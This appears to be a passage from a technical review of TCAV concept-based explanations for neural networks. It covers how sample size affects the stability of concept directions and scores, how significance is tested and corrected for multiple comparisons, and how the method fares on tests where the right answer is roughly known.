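Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance of the fitted directions falls roughly as 1/N in every setting they tested. They used values of N between 10 and 300. At each N they fitted 50 directions and measured their variance, and they repeated this ten times. The pools ranged from 1,000 images to 50,000 texts. The networks included ResNet-50 and three other image classifiers, a small network for tabular data, two language models, and two models that combine images with text.

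The curves they fitted to the results are less uniform. Each has the form a/N + b, where b is a floor that more negatives do not lower. For texture concepts in the second block of ResNet-50, the curves give:

| Method | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

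If variance were exactly proportional to 1/N, it would fall 30-fold. The difference of means comes close to this reduction, but the SVM's variance hardly falls with the extra negatives. This fits the low similarity between SVM refits in *FastCAV*. For directions of unit length, the variance equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between independent refits, so similarities of 0.82 and 0.40 correspond to variances of 0.18 and 0.60. Wenkmann and Garreau expect some settings to converge slowly, since their theorem describes the limit of very large N.

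On the tabular data, stronger penalties on the weights lowered the variance of the direction. Changing the classifier's random starting point made almost no difference, which suggests that most of the variance there came from which negatives were drawn.

### Why the score can stay noisy

A more stable direction does not always give a more stable TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau illustrate this with Adult, a standard dataset of personal records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained a small network on the records, then used women's records as the positive set for the concept "sex = Female" and random records as the negatives. When they plotted the score against the number of negatives, N, it varied widely between draws.

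In their fitted curves for SVM directions at the first hidden layer, the standard deviation of the score across refits is about 0.45 at N = 10 and 0.24 at N = 300. The largest possible standard deviation for a score between 0 and 1 is 0.5, which occurs only when half the values are 0 and half are 1. Most refits at N = 10 must therefore have scored close to 0 or close to 1. Two analysts with the same network and the same records of women could easily have reported opposite findings.

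The pool probably adds to this noise, since random records include women. If a share p of the negatives are women, the difference of means is multiplied by 1 − p, so the analyst needs 1/(1 − p)² times as many negatives for the same precision. That is about twice as many for p = 0.3 and four times as many for p = 0.5.

The score is noisy mainly because it counts signs. Suppose the estimated sensitivity of one input is normally distributed around its true value m, with standard deviation 1/√N. The estimate is then positive with probability Φ(m√N), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

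| True sensitivity m | N = 25 | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A probability of 0.98 requires N = 4/m², so an input with half the sensitivity needs four times as many negatives. An input with no sensitivity gets a random sign no matter how precise the direction is. Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs with sensitivity at or near zero borderline points.

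All inputs in a class share one direction, so sign changes among borderline inputs do not cancel out. Suppose that 20 out of 100 zebra photographs are borderline. If their signs changed independently between refits, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If they always changed together, the score would jump by 0.2 from one refit to the next, and its standard deviation would be 0.1.

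It is less clear how often this noise persists at large N. The argument for a permanent plateau relies on inputs whose sensitivity is exactly zero in the limit, and few inputs will meet that condition. In practice, an input is borderline if its sensitivity is within about 1/√N of zero, a band that narrows as N grows. If the true sensitivities in a class are spread smoothly around zero, the share of inputs in the band also falls as 1/√N, so the variance of the score falls as 1/N. A long plateau requires many inputs with nearly the same, very small sensitivity. This can happen where the rest of the network is linear, since all inputs then have the same sensitivity.

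Wenkmann and Garreau write that the variance of the score stayed roughly constant in most settings, but several of their own fitted curves fall:

| Setting | Standard deviation of the score at N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Textures, ResNet-50, third block, logistic regression | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Types of adjective, BERT, logistic regression | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| "Female", Adult, SVM | 0.45 | 0.24 |
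| Sex, Adult, difference of means | 0.43 | 0.08 |

The last two rows come from the same hidden layer. On Adult, changing the fitting method at N = 300 thus improved the score more than the thirtyfold increase in negatives did with the SVM.

### Average the scores or smooth the sign

Suppose an analyst can use 400 negatives in total. The analyst could fit one direction on all of them, or split them into 16 groups of 25, fit a direction on each group, and average the 16 scores. With the difference of means and fixed positives, the average of the 16 unscaled directions is exactly the direction fitted on all 400. The two options therefore differ only in whether the analyst averages before or after taking signs.

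Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores. If the analyst divides the negatives into s separate sets, the variance of the average is 1/s times the variance of a single score. In an experiment with 2,000 random images in total, the variance of the average fell as they increased s. The extra fits take time, but doubling s multiplied the running time by only about 1.5.

A lower variance is not the same as a smaller error. For the single input of the previous example, the two options give:

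| True sensitivity m | One fit on 400: mean (standard deviation) | 16 fits on 25: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 (0.15) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| 0.02 | 0.66 (0.48) | 0.54 (0.12) |
| 0 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.13) |

Averaging removes most of the noise when m = 0.02. When m = 0.1, where the correct sign is positive, it reduces the noise only slightly and lowers the result from 0.98 to 0.69. More refits do not correct this shift towards 0.5, because the mean depends on the number of negatives in each fit. Two studies of the same network and concept could each average thousands of refits and still report different scores if one used 25 negatives per fit and the other used 400.

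Schnoor and colleagues make this objection to averaging and propose α-TCAV instead. They fit one direction on the whole budget and replace the sign count with a smooth function of the sensitivity S:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(αS) over the inputs of the class.

A sensitivity of zero counts as one half, a strongly positive one as nearly 1, and a strongly negative one as nearly 0. The parameter α sets how sharply the function rises. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score, and an α near zero gives every input a value near 0.5.

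To choose α, Schnoor and colleagues assume that, for a fixed input, S is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/N. Here N stands for the effective number of examples behind the direction, which can include the positives. They single out two values:

- α* = √(N/(s − 1)) / σ gives the same expected score as averaging s separate fits.
- α† = √N / σ gives the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if the analyst starts from the assumption that all values of μ are equally likely.

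With σ = 1, N = 400 and s = 16, α* is about 5.2 and α† is 20. An estimated sensitivity of 0.1 then counts as 0.70 with α* and 0.98 with α†. An estimated sensitivity of 0.02 counts as 0.54 with α* and 0.66 with α†. The ordinary score counts both sensitivities as 1.

Schnoor and colleagues prove that the score with α* never has a larger variance than the average of s scores, nor a larger mean squared error with respect to any fixed target. This is because it equals the expected average of the scores from the separate fits, given the direction from the pooled data, so it has none of the extra noise from splitting the data. For a neutral concept, its variance is about a third lower. Its expected value is the same, so it is still pulled towards 0.5.

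The score with α† is less cautious, and it does not converge for a neutral concept either. When μ = 0, it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the size of N, so its standard deviation is 0.29, compared with 0.5 for the sign. As N grows, the sensitivity shrinks towards zero, but α† grows at the same rate, so the score varies as much as before. With a fixed α, the score of a neutral concept would approach 0.5, but it would depend on the sizes of sensitivities, which have no common scale across layers. The probability from α† also concerns only the direction of the effect, so with enough data, a tiny positive sensitivity gives a value near 1.

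A class contains inputs with different gradients, and noise in the direction affects each of them differently. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its own standard deviation, τ. For the difference of means, this is

τ² = Var₁(g·a)/n₁ + Var₂(g·a)/n₂,

where g is the input's gradient, and Var₁ and Var₂ are the variances of g·a over the negatives and the positives. The analyst needs only the dot product of g with each picture's activations, not the full covariance matrix. The score with α† is the average of Φ(S/τ), and the score with α* is the average of Φ(S/(τ√(s − 1))).

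For example, if the gradient g is (0.5, −0.2) and the two activations are uncorrelated with variance 1 in both sets, the variance of g·a in each set is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. With 50 pictures per set, τ² is 0.0116 and τ is about 0.11. If the unscaled direction gives this input a sensitivity of 0.1, the input counts as 0.82 with α† and, for s = 16, as 0.59 or 0.60 with α*, depending on rounding.

The proof about α* does not fully match usual practice. It treats the positives as random and splits them into s batches along with the negatives, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau use all the positives in every fit. It also assumes normally distributed directions with a known covariance, and the exact result may fail when the analyst has to estimate that covariance. An analyst who wants to describe only the noise from the negatives can leave out the second term of τ². The resulting probabilities apply to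 these particular positives, not to the concept in general.

Schnoor and colleagues compared the methods on photographs of birds. They fitted a small non-linear classifier to the fixed features of a ResNet-18 and computed differences of means for ten attributes and ten species, using 40, 160 and 400 examples. They redrew each set 250 times and used five batches for the averaged scores. The score with α* had the lowest variance, and the ordinary TCAV score had the highest. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. In this experiment, the variance fell as N grew for every method, though more slowly than 1/N, and did not reach a permanent plateau even for the ordinary score.

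The same experiment also checked the effect of the choice of examples. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a direction fitted on pooled photographs partly separates species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute inside each species and averaging the differences. The share of inputs with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two references. α† agreed best with the signs from the pooled reference, while α* was generally better against the species-balanced one. For some smoothed scores, the error against the balanced reference rose slightly as N grew, because reducing the noise made the systematic difference between the directions easier to see. An analyst who used only the pooled direction would therefore have become more confident in the wrong answer.

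### A stable direction or a stable score

Advice on sample size is usually based on the classifier's accuracy. *FastCAV* varied the sizes of the positive and negative sets together and found that accuracy stayed high on three image-classification networks once each set had more than 60 examples. It recommends at least 60 examples per concept. With that size fixed, drawing more negative sets made the accuracy estimate steadier but barely changed its average.

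Sixty examples may be too few for broad concepts. In *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, training sets with 30 or 50 positives gave low accuracies for some concepts, and the accuracies varied widely between layers. Accuracy improved with larger sets and was highest at 1,000. Good accuracy also doesn't guarantee a stable direction. With 60 examples per set on ResNet-50, the SVM in *FastCAV* averaged 87% accuracy, but the similarity between its refits was only 0.40.

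For a stable direction, such as one for comparing concepts or removing one from a network, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many negatives as is practical. Eventually, though, the number of positives limits the precision. If both sets have total variance V, the variance of the direction is V/n₁ + V/n₂ for n₁ positives and n₂ negatives. With 50 positives, it is 0.040V for 50 negatives, 0.022V for 500 and 0.020V for an unlimited number. After the first few hundred negatives, the analyst gains more from finding new positives. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed that larger positive sets also stabilise the direction, but they caution that a large set can still represent the concept poorly.

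**For a stable score**, the analyst can choose the numbers in three steps.

1. Run about 20 refits and compute the standard deviation of their scores. To estimate the average score with a standard error of e, the number of refits should be about (standard deviation / e)². For e = 0.05, this means 9 refits if the standard deviation is 0.15, but 81 if it is 0.45.
2. Double the number of negatives per refit and compute the average again. If it moves away from 0.5, the smaller sets were pulling it towards the middle, and the analyst should use larger ones.
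3. Check that the pool is large enough. A pool of 1,000 images contains only 16 separate sets of 60. Further refits reuse the same images, so the formula in step 1 makes the average look more precise than it is.

If the pool is too small for enough separate refits, the score with α* offers similar stability from a single fit. The score with α† is better for an analyst who wants to know how certain the sign is for each input. Either way, published results should include the number of negatives per fit, which affects the average score, and the number of refits, which affects the precision of that average. Wenkmann and Garreau advise setting these numbers separately for each network, layer and implementation.

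## Testing whether a score differs from chance

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a direction and a TCAV score, and in layers near the output that score is often close to 0 or 1. A high score for "striped" is therefore evidence about stripes only if directions made from random pictures rarely score as high.

### The t-test against 0.5

Kim and colleagues apply a two-sided t-test to the scores from their refits, typically 500, with an expected score of 0.5 as the null hypothesis. For s refits with mean score x̄ and standard deviation d, the test statistic is

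t = (x̄ − 0.5) / (d/√s).

The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero if the expected score were 0.5. Kim and colleagues accept a concept if p is below α/m, a Bonferroni correction that divides the usual threshold α by the number of hypotheses m. They use m = 2, so with α = 0.05 the threshold is 0.025.

The analyst chooses s, and t grows with its square root. Suppose the mean score is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.05:

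| Refits | t | p | Lowest mean above 0.5 that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.015 | 0.527 |
| 500 | 13.4 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.505 |

The effect is 0.03, or 0.6 standard deviations, in both rows. The extra refits only make the estimate of the average more precise. Since few concepts have an expected score of exactly 0.5, almost any concept becomes significant with enough refits. Analysts should therefore report the mean score, its standard deviation and the number of refits alongside the p-value.

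The t-test works poorly when each refit can only score 0 or 1. In the "necktie" experiment by Aslam and colleagues, 16 of the 30 SVM refits scored 1, which gives t = 0.36. With the same mean and spread over 1,000 refits, t would be 2.1 and p would fall below 0.05, although the sign from any one refit would still be nearly random. When the vector was computed as a difference of means instead, all 30 refits scored 1, so the standard deviation was 0 and t is undefined.

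### Null scores from random directions

Later work compares the concept's scores with null scores. Nicolson and colleagues run 30 refits with the same positives and fit further directions between pairs of random sets. They then apply a two-sided Welch test, a t-test that allows the two groups of scores to have different variances:

t = (x̄_c − x̄₀) / √(d_c²/s_c + d₀²/s₀).

Here c marks the concept's scores and 0 marks the null scores. Nicolson and colleagues require p below 0.01 and compare a concept's score with the mean null score rather than with 0.5, though they report that this mean is often very close to 0.5. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) also builds a control group from pairs of random sets, and assumes that the group's expected score is 0.5.

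That expectation holds when no inputs have zero sensitivity. Swapping two random sets then reverses the direction and turns a score of x into 1 − x, so the average is 0.5 if each set is equally likely to serve as the positive one. Inputs with zero sensitivity lower this average because, as Schnoor and colleagues point out, the TCAV score counts zero and negative sensitivities alike. If 20% of the inputs have zero sensitivity, the scores for the two orders add up to 0.8, so the expected null score is 0.4. In a test against 0.5, a concept with no effect could then appear to oppose the class significantly.

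The symmetry also fails if the same random set is always the positive one. The Captum tutorial pairs the first of its four random sets with each of the other three. Suppose the rest of the network is linear and each concept vector is computed as a difference of means. If the first set has the highest average zebra logit, all three null scores are 1.

The tutorial's test for "striped" also treats two dependent sets of scores as independent samples. It compares the "striped" scores from four fits with the "random" scores from the same fits, but each "random" score is just 1 minus the "striped" score. For example, one fit gives 0.98 for "striped" and 0.02 for "random". As a result, t is √2 times too large and has 6 degrees of freedom instead of 3, so a p-value that should be 0.18 comes out as 0.05. This hardly matters for "striped", whose scores are close to 1, but it could make a weaker concept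 look significant.

Comparing a concept's scores with actual null scores, rather than with a fixed 0.5, can change the result. If 30 refits give scores with a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a t-test against 0.5 gives t = 3.3. If 30 null scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, a Welch test between the two groups gives t = 0.8. But the Welch test still compares averages, so with 500 scores in each group and the same means and standard deviations, t is 3.3 again. Even then, if the null scores are normally distributed, 88% of them lie at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's average does.

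### What the refits have in common

All refits in these tests use the same network and negative pool, and usually the same positive set, so the p-value only accounts for variation in which negatives are drawn from that pool. In the portrait example, "female" scored 0.8 against random objects and 0.2 against male portraits, and with enough refits both scores could be highly significant. The score might also change with different positives or a network retrained from another random seed, which more refits of the same kind would not show.

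Using the same positives in every refit can let a meaningless concept pass the t-test. Suppose an analyst labels one random set of pictures as the "concept" and uses the difference of means to fit it against each of s other random sets of the same size from the same pool. If the rest of the network is linear, each refit scores 1 when the "concept" pictures have a higher average logit than the negatives, and 0 otherwise. Because all s + 1 sets come from the same pool, the "concept" set is equally likely to have any rank by average logit. The number of refits that score 1 is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to s.

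With 20 refits, the "concept" passes the t-test at 0.025 if at most 5 or at least 15 refits score 1, counting unanimous results as significant. That covers 12 of the 21 possible outcomes, or 57%. With 500 refits, the share rises to 90%. Under the Welch test with 30 refits and a threshold of 0.01, 39% of outcomes would pass if the null scores split evenly between 0 and 1.

Nicolson and colleagues avoid this extreme case by leaving out layers followed only by linear steps. In their experiments with synthetic pictures, they also keep only directions with at least 90% accuracy on held-out pictures. A random "concept" would almost certainly fail that check, but a real concept unrelated to the class could pass it. *SPACE* draws a new sample of the concept's examples for each fit, so its scores reflect some of the variation in the positives, but only among the examples already collected.

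The inputs used to compute the score are also a sample, and Schnoor and colleagues treat this sampling as a separate source of randomness. A score of 0.53 from 50 zebra photographs has a standard error of up to 0.07, more than twice the score's distance from 0.5. Refitting the direction on different negative examples does not reduce this error.

Refits are not fully independent even in their negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau derive the benefit of averaging for separate negative sets, but in their main experiments they draw the sets from a fixed pool, so the sets can overlap. Two sets of 60 from a pool of 1,000 share 3.6 pictures on average, and their means have a correlation of about ρ = 60/1,000 = 0.06. If the scores are correlated to the same degree, s refits are worth only

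s / (1 + (s − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 500 refits this is about 16. The t of 13.4 in the earlier example then falls to 2.4 and p rises to about 0.03, which misses Kim and colleagues' threshold. The adjustment is necessary if the conclusion is meant to hold for pictures of this kind in general, not only for the 1,000 in the pool.

### Shuffling the concept labels

Pfau and colleagues replaced the t-test with a permutation test in RCAV, their method that takes an actual step along the concept direction. They fit each concept against the others in its group, such as one texture against the other textures, with 100 to 300 pictures per concept. The test has three steps:

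1. Fit the direction with the correct labels. Find the share of class inputs whose predicted probability rises or stays the same after the step, and subtract 0.5 to get S.
2. Shuffle the concept labels among the pictures, refit the direction and compute S again. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Take as p the share of shuffled fits in which |S| is at least as large as with the correct labels.

Shuffling changes both the positive and negative sets, so the null scores include variation from the positive examples, which ordinary refits leave out. The p-value also depends on how widely the null scores spread, not on how precisely the analyst knows their average, so more shuffles make it more accurate but do not push it towards zero.

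To measure false positives, Pfau and colleagues paired concepts with classes that seemed unrelated to them, testing colours on "apron" and textures on "great white shark". They tested five layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. TCAV with its t-test found a significant effect every time, even after a Bonferroni correction. RCAV found one in 5% of cases for colour and 13% for texture before the correction, and in none after it.

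RCAV also measures sensitivity differently from TCAV, so they varied the test and the measure separately for textures and sharks. These are the false-positive rates before correction:

| Test | RCAV's sensitivity | TCAV's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with uniformly random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Changing the test made a large difference with either measure, but the permutation test alone did not fix TCAV. The samples seem small, since the percentages fit 15 tests (three textures at five layers), which would make 13% two tests. The comparison also relies on intuition about what is unrelated. A network might recognise sharks partly by their plain skin, in which case some of the "false" positives would be correct. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the network's true sensitivity in these cases.

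The permutation test cannot show which difference between the sets produced the effect. If the striped pictures are close-ups and the others are not, only the correct labels separate close-ups from ordinary views, so p can be small even if the stripes have no effect. The test is also uninformative if the rest of the network is linear, because every direction then has the most extreme score possible, whether or not the labels are shuffled, and p is 1 for every concept.

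A stricter test may miss real effects. When Pfau and colleagues repeated two of Kim and colleagues' experiments, every TCAV result was significant, while RCAV found significant effects only in some layers. Nobody knows which effects are real in these experiments, so they cannot show whether RCAV missed any.

The choice of concept set affects how often the test gives false negatives. An analyst can represent "red" by patches of colour or by photographs of red objects. Pfau and colleagues recommend the set whose null scores vary least, which gives the fewest false negatives. Suppose "red" scores 0.8 with either set and the null scores are normally distributed around 0.5. If their standard deviation is 0.1, p is 0.003, but if it is 0.2, p is 0.13 and the analyst would dismiss the same score as chance. The analyst should choose the set before computing the concept's own score, since trying several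 sets and keeping the lowest p-value adds further tests.

### Many concepts, layers and classes

A study of 5 concepts at 6 layers for 10 classes involves 300 tests. If no concept had any effect and every p-value were valid, an average of 15 tests would have p-values below 0.05. Kim and colleagues' threshold of 0.025 would reduce these false positives to 7.5, and Nicolson and colleagues' threshold of 0.01 would reduce them to 3.

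A full Bonferroni correction sets the threshold at 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it can miss many real effects. It also requires a lot of computation for permutation tests, which need about 6,000 shuffles to measure a p-value that small. The correction doesn't help when a test produces p-values that are too small, as the t-test's 100% false-positive rate shows.

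Controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, is less strict. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. To keep the rate at or below 5%, the analyst sorts the 300 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position j at which the p-value is at most j × 0.05/300, and accepts the first j results. The threshold rises from 0.0033 at position 20 to 0.0067 at position 40. If the 20th p-value is 0.003 and no later one meets its threshold, the analyst accepts 20 results.

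In *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, Janik and Sankaran (2022) considered this procedure for screening many candidate directions. They note that its guarantee requires independent tests, so the same random samples can't be reused for several candidates. TCAV studies usually break this condition because they use one concept direction for all ten classes and may use the same negatives for several concepts. A stricter version of the procedure allows any kind of dependence between tests and, for 300 tests, divides every threshold by about 6.3.

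Tied scores are another obstacle. Janik and Sankaran define p as the share of random directions that score at least as high as the candidate. When a candidate scores 1, p is therefore the share of random directions that also score 1, which can be half of them in a late layer, although they write that it must be zero. To avoid ties, they replaced the score with the standard deviation of the sensitivities across inputs. They then estimated the null distribution from the bulk of the candidates, assuming that most have no effect. In a small simulation with 500 random directions, the directions they selected generally matched the boundaries between the classes. However, their measure does not show whether a concept raises or lowers the class probability, and it is zero for a concept that changes that probability at the same rate for every input.

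*Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) controls the false-discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the concept variables that preserve the correlations between concepts but add no information about the prediction. The method selects a concept only if it matters clearly more to the prediction than its copy does. Xu and colleagues report that this kept the false-discovery rate under control in experiments on synthetic and real data.

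## Testing the method where the answer is known

A TCAV score can be far from chance and still be wrong, because the direction used to compute it may capture something other than the labelled concept. To check for this, researchers have built networks and datasets where they know, at least roughly, what the predictions depend on, and compared the TCAV scores with that knowledge.

### Captions of varying reliability

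Kim and colleagues collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption naming the class into each one. They then trained four networks, each on a version of this dataset in which they had replaced a different share of the captions, from 0% to 100%, with random words such as "rabbit".

A network trained on these pictures could learn to recognise the object, use the caption, or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions, where accuracy would fall if the network had relied on the caption. They then fitted an "image" direction from pictures of the class and a "caption" direction from captions with the surrounding pixels shuffled.

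The scores followed the accuracies. All four networks relied mainly on the object to recognise cabs, and "image" had a high score in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the "image" score both rose as the captions became less reliable.

Kim and colleagues call this ground truth approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the object is enough for a correct answer, but the network may still use captions when they are present. Suppose the object adds 4 to the "cab" logit and the caption adds 3. The network would recognise cabs without captions, even though the caption has nearly as much influence as the object. Testing the network on pictures with contradictory captions, such as a cab labelled "cucumber", would reveal the caption's influence. Captions are uninformative by design only in the version where every caption is random.

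The "image" concept was also an easy test. Its positive examples are pictures of the class itself, so a step towards them should raise the class logit in any network that recognises the object. The "caption" direction is harder to interpret because it may reflect the shuffled pixels as well as the letters. Shuffled pictures without a caption would be matched negatives for it.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 people online and showed them pictures alongside saliency maps from the networks trained with fully reliable and fully random captions. The participants rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they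 were right. This is evidence against using saliency maps for this question, but it does not show that people would interpret TCAV scores better, since the participants did not see any.

### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues gained more control with Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each picture contains four shapes. Every shape has a colour, a form and a texture, and every combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". A network can label all the classes correctly only if it represents all the properties.

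In the first version of the dataset, all combinations were equally likely. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers, as they should. In the second version, only triangles could be red, and "red" also scored high for "striped triangles", although colour is not part of the class definition. Of the 5,000 test pictures, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network recognised every one. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network is unlikely to use red and that the entanglement of red with triangles caused the misleading score.

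The concept pictures alone could produce this result. The positive pictures for "red" contain only red shapes, which in this version are all triangles, while the negatives are random pictures. If the nine permitted pairs of colour and form are equally common, one ninth of the shapes in the negatives are red and one third are triangles. A concept vector computed as the difference of means then gives red a weight of 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, and triangles a weight of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A network that responds to triangles and ignores colour would therefore have a positive sensitivity to "red". Nicolson and colleagues used linear classifiers, which would give different weights. Using matched negatives, in this case blue and green triangles, would reduce the triangle weight to zero.

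In a third version of the dataset, all triangles were red and no other shapes were. The "red" and "triangle" directions became almost as similar as directions from two refits of the same concept. But the positive pictures for both concepts were then red triangles, so the directions would be similar whatever the network had learned. The training data also contained no red squares or blue triangles to use as matched negatives.

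It is less certain that the network in the second version ignored red. It classified every striped triangle correctly, so it did not require red, but red could still have raised the logit. Every red shape in that version is a triangle, so a network could use red as evidence of a triangle without making a mistake. One could test this by showing the network striped red squares and checking whether the "striped triangles" logit rises.

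TCAV did better when Nicolson and colleagues made some classes depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". Directions fitted on pictures with stripes on the left scored high for this class, while the scores for directions fitted on pictures with stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from the null scores.

### Different layers, different answers

Results on Elements also contradicted each other between layers. For "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to count towards the class at the fourth of six convolutional layers and against it at the fifth. Classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate at both layers, so poor accuracy does not explain the difference. Each picture contains four shapes, so adding a cross leaves less room for a red square, and the positive result at the fourth layer is probably wrong.

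To measure how common such contradictions are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score for each concept and class:

consistency = |2q − 1|,

where q is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the mean null score. It is 1 if all layers agree on the sign of the effect and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where they tested 16 concepts and 6 classes at eight layers. A mean of 0.868 implies that, on average, 93% of the layers were on the same side. If each layer's sign were random, the mean for eight layers would be about 0.27.

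Layers still disagreed fairly often. The consistency score was below 0.5 for 158 of 690 concept-class combinations on Elements and 13 of 96 on ImageNet, so in those combinations more than a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. Agreement between layers is also weak evidence of correctness, because every layer's direction comes from the same pictures. If all the red shapes are triangles, the "red" direction can also encode "triangle" at every layer.

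Nicolson and colleagues prove that directions in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a possible periodic part that repeats along the first direction. Most networks break this condition because they replace negative values with zero. Adding 0.5 to an activation of 1 then raises the next value by 0.5, but adding 0.5 to an activation of −1 changes nothing. No single change in the later layer matches both cases, so directions with the same label at different layers test somewhat different things.

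### Hiding the concept in a photograph

The right answer is unknown for ordinary photographs, but an analyst can approximate it by hiding the concept. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) blacked out each concept in 100 pictures that showed it and averaged the drop in the predicted probability of a class. Across three networks, the rank correlation between these drops and TCAV scores was between 0.19 and 0.32 for photographs of faces and between 0.03 and 0.12 for photographs of objects and scenes.

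These low correlations do not show that most of the scores were wrong, because the two methods measure different things. Blacking out a concept measures the size of a change in probability, whereas TCAV counts the signs of small changes in a logit. The test also favours the alternative that Tokas and colleagues propose, which hides concepts in a similar way. They argue for it partly on the grounds that changing the positive or negative set moves the concept direction even though the network's output stays the same. But hiding a concept also involves a contrast. A face with a black patch over the mouth differs from an unsmiling face, and their method requires a choice among seven ways of filling the patch.

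Aslam and colleagues based their expected answers on correlations in the training data. For their hair-colour network, they expected "necktie" to have a low score for "blonde", because the network might use neckties as a shortcut. This standard is weaker because a correlation shows that a shortcut was available, not that the network used it.

### Classifiers trained on a clinical sign

Rahman and colleagues trained networks to detect real clinical signs and then checked whether TCAV could identify the sign each network had learned. They used seven signs from a melanoma checklist, including the pigment network, visible blood vessels and a blue-whitish veil. Their 33,126 lesion photographs had no expert labels for these signs, so they estimated the labels using a model trained on a smaller, expert-labelled collection.

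They compared TCAV with a counterfactual audit, which uses an image generator with one setting for each sign. The generator draws an artificial lesion twice, first with one setting at 0 and then with it at 1, keeping the other settings and the random starting noise the same. The change in the classifier's logit is the effect of that setting.

Their first known-target controls were flawed. They trained a network to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil estimates from the quarter with the lowest. Only 41 of the 33,126 images had a veil estimate of 0.5 or more, so the groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in veil. They differed by 1.22 in blood vessels. The audit indicated that the network responded much more to the vessel and pigmentation settings than to the veil setting, so the control failed.

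Rahman and colleagues then built matched controls for four signs: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded). They matched each image with a high estimate for the sign to one that had a low estimate but the same diagnosis and similar values for the other six signs. The two groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the chosen sign and by at most 0.158 in any other. For each sign, they trained three ResNet-50 networks from different random seeds and one vision transformer, making 16 controls in all.

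TCAV passed a control if the correct sign had the highest mean score of the seven and differed significantly from random directions in at least six of eight settings. The settings combined two layers, two ways of choosing the concept pictures and two groups of test lesions. The audit passed if the correct sign had the largest positive and significant effect for at least three of four types of starting lesion.

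| Measure | Counterfactual audit | TCAV, own code | TCAV, Captum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls passed | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 0 of 3 |
| Rank correlation between seeds | 0.883 | 0.318 | 0.209 |
| Rank correlation between different classifiers | 0.717 | 0.072 | 0.252 |
| Permuted-label ratio (limit 0.25) | 0.023 | 0.834 | 0.889 |
| The same ratio after removing differences in output scale | 0.47 | 0.834 | 0.889 |

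TCAV passed 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls but none of the four vision transformer controls. This may be because Rahman and colleagues fitted the directions on an average over all tokens, most of which represent image patches, while only the class token from the transformer's last block reaches the output. Four of the eight settings used the last block, so failing there was enough to fail the control.

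The choice of negatives may also have lowered TCAV's results. Rahman and colleagues matched the images used to train the controls, but not those used to fit the concept directions. For each sign, the positives came from the tenth of the images with the highest estimates, and the negatives were random images from the rest. If lesions with a strong veil also tend to be strongly pigmented, the "veil" direction will also reflect pigmentation. TCAV could then score "veil" as high as "pigmentation" for a network trained only on pigmentation.

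The results from Captum are less informative because Rahman and colleagues ran it on only three matched controls, using its default settings at the last layer, where 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1. They also found an error that made version 0.9.0 report an accuracy of 0.5 even for two perfectly separable sets. The error did not affect the scores, but analysts could not have used that accuracy to judge a direction.

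The low correlation between seeds means that TCAV ranked the signs differently for networks that differed only in their random starting point and training order. The audit's correlation between seeds was 0.883, so the networks probably responded in similar ways and much of the disagreement came from TCAV. However, a stable method is not necessarily correct. A regression of the logit on the estimated signs had a correlation of 0.976 between seeds, but it described the melanoma classifiers differently from the audit.

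### When the concept pictures and the control share a source

TCAV passed the flawed veil control in six of eight settings. Rahman and colleagues call this result circular because the same veil estimates determined both the control's training labels and TCAV's concept pictures.

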